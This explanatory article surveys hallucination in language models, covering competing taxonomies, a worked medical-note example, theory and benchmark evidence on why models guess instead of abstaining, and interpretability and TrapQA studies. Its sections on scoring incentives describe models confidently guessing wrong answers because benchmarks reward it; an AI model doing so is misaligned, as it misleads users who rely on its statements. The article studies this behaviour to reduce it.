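# Hallucination in language models: how errors arise, and how task scope, vocabulary and context affect them

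## What is a hallucination, and what kinds are there?

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. A language model is a program that continues text, and it writes the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model asked about a bookshop that does not exist may describe its stock, and a model summarizing a hospital report may move an injury from the left side to the right. Hallucinations usually read as smoothly as correct statements, so their style gives readers little warning.

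The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning more than once. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it was first used approvingly for programs that fill in missing detail in an image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) starts the history of the present sense with machine translation, where researchers in 2019 used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then adopted the word, followed by people working on chatbots, and each group had a somewhat different idea of what the output should agree with.

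### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

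p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

None of the factors in this product measures whether the text is true. Suppose the text so far is "The first Ebola vaccine won approval in", and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "2019", which is correct, and 0.1 to "2021" (these probabilities are invented). One answer in ten will contain the wrong year, and the model will generate the rest of that answer as a continuation of text that includes the error.

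A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts the token probabilities. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and at T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.99 and 0.01. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) links higher temperatures to a higher risk of hallucination because the sampler picks rare tokens more often. Hallucinations can still occur at a low temperature, since the most probable token can be false.

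The probabilities come from training, which Huang and colleagues divide into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and in doing so learns grammar and many facts. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer. A model's *stored knowledge* is what it can reproduce from training alone. Its *context* is everything it can read when it answers: instructions, question, documents, data and earlier turns of the conversation. Both affect the same probabilities, and the finished sentence doesn't show which of the two a given word came from.

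A *factuality error* is a statement that conflicts with the facts of the world. A *faithfulness error* is a statement that conflicts with the supplied text or instructions, or goes beyond them. A sentence can contain either error or both. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a summary that includes the words "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful because the passage it summarizes states that water has a smell.

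Some further terms recur in experiments on the subject.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Closed-book question | A question that a model has to answer from stored knowledge alone, without documents or search |
| Abstention | A reply in which the model declines to answer or states that it does not know |
| Task scope | How many facts, constraints or sub-tasks one request contains |
| Decomposition | Splitting one task into smaller steps, each with its own model call |
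| Glossary injection | Placing definitions of the relevant terms in the context before the question |
| Structured context | Facts in labelled form, such as records, tables or a graph of entities and relations |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Searching a collection for relevant passages and placing them in the context |
| Hallucination rate | The hallucinated share of some unit (claims, answers, or answers that are not correct); the figure means nothing without its unit |
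| Model judge | A language model that grades the answers of another model, or its own |
| Ablation | An experiment that switches parts of a method on and off to see what each contributes |

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The oldest classification still in wide use was made for summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles, each with four one-sentence summaries from then-current neural systems and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked every part of each summary that the article did not support and sorted these parts by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article, while an *extrinsic* one adds material from outside it. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system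 described his rival Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because it combines the article's own terms into a claim the article does not support. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

The counts show that this scheme has little to do with truth. All three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73.1% of the best system's summaries and in 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences. The journalists had presumably not invented anything; the opening sentence of a BBC article often contains facts that the body leaves out. Journalists and systems differed clearly only in intrinsic errors, which appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems'. To check truth, Maynez and colleagues ran a second round in which annotators could consult Wikipedia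 and Google, and more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations proved false. The researchers were willing to accept the true ones, arguing that a good summary may draw on background knowledge.

Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Under these definitions, the two London examples switch categories. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because it contradicts an article about a man named Zac, and Khan's supposed earlier term as mayor becomes extrinsic because the article does not confirm it. Counts of "extrinsic hallucinations" are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same definition, and papers often use different ones.

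### Factuality and faithfulness

Both of these schemes need a source text, but much of what people ask a chatbot comes without one. Huang and colleagues built their classification for that situation. It first divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness errors, each with subtypes.

A *factual contradiction* is a factuality error that conflicts with a known fact. It may name the wrong entity ("Thomas Edison invented the telephone") or the wrong relation between the right entities ("Edison invented the light bulb", which he improved). A *factual fabrication* is a claim that nobody can check against established knowledge, such as that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. Fabrications also include overclaims, such as that the tower is widely recognised as the start of green architecture.

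Faithfulness errors have three subtypes. *Instruction inconsistency* means that the model did a different task from the one in the prompt, such as answering a question that the user wanted translated into Spanish. *Context inconsistency* means that the answer conflicts with the supplied text. *Logical inconsistency* means that the answer contradicts itself, typically because the result conflicts with a line of working. Logical inconsistency is an odd fit for this category, since it needs no supplied text, and a strict reader could also call a wrong sum a factual error.

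*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the same two halves into eleven classes to train a model that detects and corrects errors. It makes two changes that matter in practice. It counts *information omission* as a hallucination when the task calls for a complete account, even though an omission is not a statement. *Baseless information*, meaning content the context doesn't support, counts only when the task demands strict adherence to the context, so invention in response to a story-writing prompt is not an error.

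### Hallucination apart from factual error

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that Huang and colleagues conflate two problems, because factual truth has to be checked against an outside authority, while hallucination concerns consistency with what the model had access to. They therefore treat factual error separately and redefine the older terms. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the *training data* and is neither supported nor refuted by the input.

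Their examples are about the Olympic Games. A user asks in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Games, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers "Tokyo". That is wrong, since Paris hosted them later, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination. "Cape Town" would be a hallucination, because no Summer Games ever took place there. If the context contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination. It is true but contradicts the document.

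The reason for the split is that the two problems have different remedies. Abstention prevents hallucinated content but adds nothing to the model's knowledge, while retrieved documents can correct outdated knowledge. However, outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist, for which no training data could support an answer. Most of what people ask falls between these two cases, where the definition is hard to apply.

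Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is a popular misconception. For example, the false claim that Edison invented the light bulb is common on the web. When a model repeats it, Huang and colleagues call the output an "imitative falsehood", which they list among hallucinations. The broader definition, in which any false statement of fact counts, fits users' needs better because the statement misleads them either way. The narrower one suits a developer who wants to know whether the fault lies in the data or in the model.

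Neither classification has become standard. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the *HalluLens* split in its experiments. Other surveys classify hallucinations by origin instead of content. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for example, sorts them by the stage (data, training or inference) at which they arise.

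### True statements that the source does not contain

Researchers disagree most sharply about how to classify additions that happen to be correct. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) imagine a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. They class the addition as extrinsic because the reference text does not mention 1797, though they allow that it may be accurate. Huang and colleagues, restating the older scheme, call a statement extrinsic only if neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify it, so an accurate date would not count as extrinsic. Bao and colleagues put such additions in a separate class, "benign", for hallucinations that a reader finds acceptable or even welcome.

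Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, extend the term furthest. They define a "procedural hallucination" as a response in which every statement is true but no item of the training data supports any of them. Their concern is reasonable, since a lucky guess is little evidence that the next answer will be right. But their formula tests each training item separately, so it would also count as a hallucination a correct conclusion that follows only from two training facts together. Few people would want to call such ordinary inference an error.

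Liu and colleagues try to resolve the dispute by making its unstated premise explicit. They argue that an evaluation always assumes a *reference world* (what is true for the purpose at hand), a *view* (the part of that world available to the model) and a *conflict policy* (which source takes precedence when two conflict). Under those assumptions, an evaluator marks each claim in an answer true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, a prompt might contain the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question of where he lives. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination when the passage is the authority but correct when the real world is.

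The framework makes clear what people are arguing about in such cases. Its weakness is that it does not count claims labelled "unknown" as hallucinations. A lot of invented detail falls under this label because nobody can refute it from the source, even though it should not be there.

### One medical note, six faulty sentences

An invented example shows how far the schemes diverge. The prompt contains a request to summarise the following note for the patient's family doctor.

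1. Woman, 67, type 2 diabetes. Allergy: penicillin.
2. Admission 3 March: pneumonia, lower left lung.
3. Doxycycline (a macrolide), 100 mg twice daily for seven days.
4. Discharge 8 March.
5. Chest X-ray due in six weeks.

The note itself is wrong about doxycycline, which belongs to a different family of antibiotics, the tetracyclines. The table classifies six sentences from a faulty summary using the published definitions.

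| Sentence in the summary | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She left hospital on 3 March." | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic |
| "The pneumonia was in the right lung." | Extrinsic ("right" is not in the note) | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic |
| "She had a fever of 39 °C on admission." | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency or factual fabrication | Intrinsic or extrinsic |
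| "Doxycycline can make the skin sensitive to sunlight." | Extrinsic, but factual | Extrinsic, not erroneous | Context inconsistency at most | Intrinsic at most |
| "Doxycycline is a macrolide." | None | None | Factual contradiction | None; a factual error only |
| "The course was two doses a day for seven days, 28 in all." | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Logical or context inconsistency | Intrinsic |

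Only the discharge date has an obvious category in every scheme. It is a date from the note, attached to the wrong event.

The invented fever is both "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" under *HalluLens*, which defines "intrinsic" to include content that the input does not support, and "extrinsic" to cover content that the input neither supports nor refutes. A family doctor would surely want the fever counted as a hallucination, but Liu and colleagues would probably class it as "unknown", and so not as a hallucination, unless the evaluator adds a rule that the note is complete.

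The sunlight warning is true and perhaps useful, but it is still a hallucination under the definition at the start of this section because it goes beyond the supplied text. More exactly, it is a faithfulness error without a factuality error. Xu and colleagues would judge it by the task, classing it as baseless information only if the doctor needs a strict record of the note. The macrolide sentence agrees with the note but is factually wrong, so it is a factuality error without a faithfulness error. Under three of the four schemes in the table, it is not a hallucination.

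The worst fault of this summary is that it never mentions the penicillin allergy. Of the schemes described here, only the one in *HAD* has a class for omissions. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucination into seven categories. One is harmful or unsafe recommendations, and a recommendation can be unsafe without containing any false statement.

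### How often each kind occurs

Few studies count hallucinations by type, and each covers one sort of task. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) covers closed-book questions, which a model answers without any documents. It turned 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" and put them to two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. Among the false answers, 34% confused one entity with another that had a similar name or was closely connected to it. Another 28% substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% gave the wrong number in the right unit. The remaining 14% included inventions with no visible origin. The paper gives a single breakdown and does not specify which model or models it covers.

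Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, most of these are factual contradictions, not fabrications, because the false answer typically named something real that was not the correct answer. The proportions partly reflect the choice of questions, which were divided equally among dates or periods, relations between people or organisations, quantities, and places, so the rates within each group are more informative. On English questions, GPT-4o answered falsely 34.2% of the time for dates and periods, 31.7% for relations, 16.5% for quantities and 12.8% for places.

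The pattern changes when the facts are in the context. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined machine summaries of reports on thrombectomy, an operation that removes a clot from a blood vessel in the brain. Of the hallucinations in those summaries, 44.74% gave the wrong side for the vessel and 30.70% misnamed the vessel that the surgeons had reopened. Like the right lung in the invented summary, these errors replace a detail in the source with a similar one. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the reports repeatedly use words for side and vessel.

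Any count of this kind depends on labels that are hard to assign. Xu and colleagues trained a detector with 14 billion parameters on about 90,000 examples. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 at best, was 35.90 for facts recalled wrongly and 26.87 for facts confused or misinterpreted. It often labeled these errors as no hallucination because it lacked background knowledge, and it mixed up the two classes. Human annotators also disagree. In *FaithBench*, where most annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, agreement was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance when only clearly faithful and clearly unwanted content was included. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate class and benign additions counted as faithful.

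### What the class decides

A model's score and rank depend on which kinds of hallucination are counted. Bao and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 on passages picked for difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49.18% of its summaries, which made it fourth best. When questionable and benign hallucinations were included, the figure rose to 83.61% and the model fell to joint seventh, largely because it added so much material that readers might welcome. GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook GPT-4o for first place. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", an example from Liu and colleagues, therefore cannot be checked until someone specifies what the output is judged against. Whether a real name missing from an approved list is an error depends on the same choice, since the name is factually correct but wrong under the instructions.

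Knowing the class of a hallucination also narrows down what could help. For a closed-book question about an obscure person, the missing fact can be added to the context. For the discharge date and the left lung, the facts were already in the note, so more documents would add nothing the model needed, but rearranging the note or checking each sentence against it might help. Instructing the model to use only the note should discourage the invented fever, but would also remove the sunlight warning. It would also preserve the macrolide error, which can only be corrected using a source outside the note.

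## By what routes do false statements enter an answer?

The classes described so far sort finished sentences, but the same false sentence can have different causes. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a chemist. The correct date may be missing from the model's training data. The model may give the date correctly when asked directly but substitute another chemist's in a longer answer. Or the prompt may include a document with the correct date, which the model misread.

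Published work supports five routes by which a false statement can enter an answer:

1. The model lacks a fact and outputs a plausible guess.
2. An internal check for unfamiliar subjects fails, and the model answers where it would normally decline.
3. A common association from training outweighs what the prompt says.
4. The model misreads or ignores text in its context.
5. The model builds on an error from earlier in the same answer.

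One answer can involve several of these.

### Guessing when a fact is missing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, when the real date is in autumn.

Some errors of this kind simply repeat errors in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would still make errors if every sentence it trained on were true. Their proof compares generating statements with an easier job, which they call "Is-It-Valid": looking at a statement and classifying it as valid or erroneous. Half of the test statements for this job come from true text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the job if one reads its probabilities as verdicts. With |E| for the number of possible errors,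 a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_IIV is the share of test statements that the verdicts get wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real frequency in text.

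The proof treats statements above and below the probability threshold of 1/|E| separately. A false statement above the threshold has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model must give the statements below the threshold about the same total probability as they have in real text. Few of these statements are true, and the model gives each true one very little probability, so most of the total goes to false statements.

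A birthday example shows how the terms work. Suppose a person's birthday never occurs in the training data, although text about such people normally gives one. A model with no information about the date can only give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is judged an error, including the correct one, and the judgments are wrong on the valid half of the test. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. (The 2 in 2/364 counts the correct date and "I don't know", which is also valid.) The true error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a reply that the training text doesn't contain, so δ equals 1 and the bound is uninformative.

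The theorem rules out only a model that is both free of errors and well calibrated on facts it could not learn, so a poorly calibrated model could still avoid hallucinating. Pre-training pushes towards calibration, because a model can lower its training loss by rescaling probabilities that are too high or too low. Later training can make calibration worse.

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the number that a model cannot learn depends on how many occur only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's here: the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur once, then roughly a fifth of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays never occurred, and there the model has nothing to go on. Formally, with sr for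 the share of facts seen once, N for the number of training examples and |E| now for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate (sr) of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, a calibrated model must err on at least 18.0% of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can achieve an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is close to the best achievable rate. The bound assumes that each answer is random, independent of all others and can be written in only one way.

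*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version in *Nature*, cites an empirical study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the relationship. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as expected, since capitals recur constantly. But they also invent book and article references, even though most real references occur many times. Kalai and colleagues suspect that these errors have a different cause, which is that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles.

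### Why guessing survives later training

Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know" in all these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while an abstention scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better on average whenever the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate it below a reply that contains factual errors.

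Of two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The last two rows of the table give results for the same answers under different scoring.

| SimpleQA, scoring rule not stated to the model | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
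| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per question, no penalty for errors | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Points per question, penalty of 3 for each error | −0.46 | −2.10 |

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction names a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

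p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right is then worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points on average, and the model should give it. At 75% the expected score is exactly 0, and at 60% it is −0.6, so the model should abstain. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error.

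In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested the abstention-credit form of this rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard against hallucination in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who judges by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule, with scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

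Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also helped without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for each error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.22 when it did. Any user can make this change to a prompt, but it has limits. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

These results show that the usual scoring makes a useful safeguard look bad. No model in this experiment was trained under the new rule, so we don't know from it whether changing benchmarks would make models hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state a confidence threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

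### Objections and follow-ups

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In one proof, they number all models and all questions, then define the correct answer to question i as different from the output of model i, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the halting problem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever finish, so a model that must answer yes or no will get infinitely many cases wrong.

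Both proofs depend on what counts as a hallucination. The numbering proof constructs a truth that differs from the model's output even when that output is "I don't know", so abstaining counts as an error. The halting proof allows only yes or no as an answer. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but few people would want to use it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. Mohsin and colleagues have shown that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a weaker result than their wording suggests and gives no estimate of how often errors occur on ordinary questions.

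*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, starts from the finding that confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 0.318 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. A training reward for correctness alone treats confident and hesitant errors the same, so *CalibraRL* adds a penalty for the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It also adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how well the model does when it attempts the same question, since some abstentions are unnecessary.

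*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines how rewarding abstention can stall training. Many training methods compare several replies to the same question and reinforce the better ones. If every reply is an abstention, all of them earn the same score, so the comparison doesn't show which to reinforce, and the model could get stuck abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026) avoids retraining by stating the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, as the rule above does.

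### When the check for unfamiliar names fails

Chat models decline some questions, and interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, has found part of the mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "directions" out of many thousands. A single direction often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

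The researchers prompted two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then searched for directions that were active on names from one group but not the other. The best ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the non-existent film "20 Angry Men" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

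Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by changing them while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma model made it refuse almost 100% of the questions, and also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. The unmodified model declined to give a birth date for an invented player called Wilson Brown, but strengthening the "known" direction made it invent an answer.

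The directions seem to affect recall itself. In these models, certain components (attention heads) copy facts from the position of a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. The "unknown" direction weakens these heads' attention to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before any training as a chatbot, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal.

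This is good evidence that the signal can control refusal, but weaker evidence of how often it causes errors in normal use. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activity they modified. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic reported a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a circuit that separates familiar from unfamiliar names determines whether the model answers or says it doesn't know, and "misfires" of this circuit can cause hallucinations. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's account of the same research for a wider audience, explains that Claude declines to answer by default and that a signal for known names switches this default off. If that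 signal fires for a name that the model recognizes but can recall little about, nothing stops the model from answering.

On this account, half-familiar names should be more likely to lead to false answers than obscure or invented ones. Neither group measured how common such cases are. The account also complements the theory of guessing, which explains why training favours answering over abstaining, but not how a network comes to do one or the other for a particular name.

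### When a common association outweighs the prompt

Many chatbots have failed on questions like "The car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive?" They recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be at the car wash. The prompt contains everything the model needs.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe such errors with what they call a key–task model. A *key* is a feature of the prompt that indicates what is being asked, such as "50 metres" or "car wash". A *task* is the kind of inference that goes with it, such as choosing transport by distance. The model's answer is a weighted mixture over all pairs of key and task:

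P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

where z is the prompt, y the answer, k a key and t a task. The weights P(k, t | z) depend on how often each pair occurred in training. Let k, t and y now stand for the correct pair and its answer, and k′, t′ and y′ for a competing "shortcut" pair and its answer. The main theorem says that, approximately,

P(y′ | z) / P(y | z) ≥ [π(k′, t′) / π(k, t)] · [P(y′ | z; k′, t′) / P(y | z; k, t)] ≥ 1

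where π is the frequency of a pair in the training data. Suppose that the shortcut pair was eight times as common as the correct one and that each pair leads to its own answer with a probability of 0.9. The wrong answer is then eight times as probable as the right one, although the prompt supports only the right one.

The theorem assumes that only the two competing keys and their two tasks matter, that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between them, and that each key-task pair leads almost exclusively to its own answer, with the shortcut pair giving its answer at least as high a probability as the correct pair gives its own. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, because if the prompt cannot change the balance, only training frequency is left to determine the answer.

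Hu and colleagues say they chose this condition to keep the mathematics tractable, and they also give a more general version. If the prompt can raise or lower the weight of any pair by at most a factor B, the shortcuts still dominate when their combined frequency is more than B² times that of the correct pairs, or more than nine times for B = 3. Under this version, the error should disappear when the prompt provides strong enough evidence for the correct pair.

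### TrapQA: similar scientists and everyday choices

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues built TrapQA, which has two parts. For the part on scientists, they compared the Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists and kept the most similar pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini then wrote a short biography that fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out only one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten.

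After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. Each model answered them in two versions, one with only the two names in the prompt and one with both full profiles. In separate conversations, the models also answered two yes-or-no probes per question, such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. The models could not search the web during the tests.

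| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Wrong, names only, when both probes were right | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
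| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

In every setting, a large share of the errors concerned facts that the model could state correctly in isolation. Both probes failed in at most 5.50% of the errors. Missing knowledge still mattered, since most models made errors several times as often when at least one probe had failed. For GPT-5.2 at high thinking, the error rate was 37.20% when at least one probe had failed and 6.25% when both had succeeded.

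A model can pass a yes-or-no probe by guessing, which would make it appear better informed than it is. A model that guessed blindly on two probes should fail both about as often as it passes both. Claude at low thinking failed both on only 25 questions and passed both on 2,233, so few of those passes probably came from two blind guesses. It is harder to rule out that Claude knew one fact and guessed the other correctly, because it failed exactly one probe on another 667 questions. The shares in the last column are therefore probably somewhat too high.

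Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini wrote the questions. The profiles almost eliminated errors for every model. This fits the general version of the theorem, but simpler explanations would also account for it. Hu and colleagues created another 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, and GPT-5.2 got 11.4% of them wrong, close to its error rate on questions about scientists.

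The weak point is the claim about frequency. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, which is the opposite of what one might expect if common associations cause the errors. These cases made up 61.30% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 at high thinking went wrong on 8.20% of them, compared with 13.52% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful associations link a person to a particular award, institution or role, and that general fame is a poor proxy for them. This is plausible, and is supported by the finding that models erred more often when they failed the probe that rules out the wrong candidate than when they failed the probe about the right one. But nobody outside the companies can count these associations in the training data, so the proposed cause remains untested.

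The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday choices like the car wash question. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Models have chosen to walk. In another, payroll scans receipts but the toll agency requires the original for a refund, and models have told the user to give payroll the original. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly in 16.2% of the questions, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning in 36.4%. On 211 questions, at least one of the four chose wrongly. As with the questions about scientists, language models wrote and checked most of the material, and the questions are deliberate traps, so the rates are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary conversations.

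### Misreading or ignoring supplied text

The trailer question also belongs here, since the prompt contained the deciding condition and the model did not act on it. So do the 99 questions on which DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning, picked the wrong scientist even though the prompt contained both profiles. But a model can also misreport text when no strong association competes with it. In the summaries of thrombectomy reports described earlier, the most common error was giving the wrong side for a blood vessel, even though "left" is no more natural than "right" in that context.

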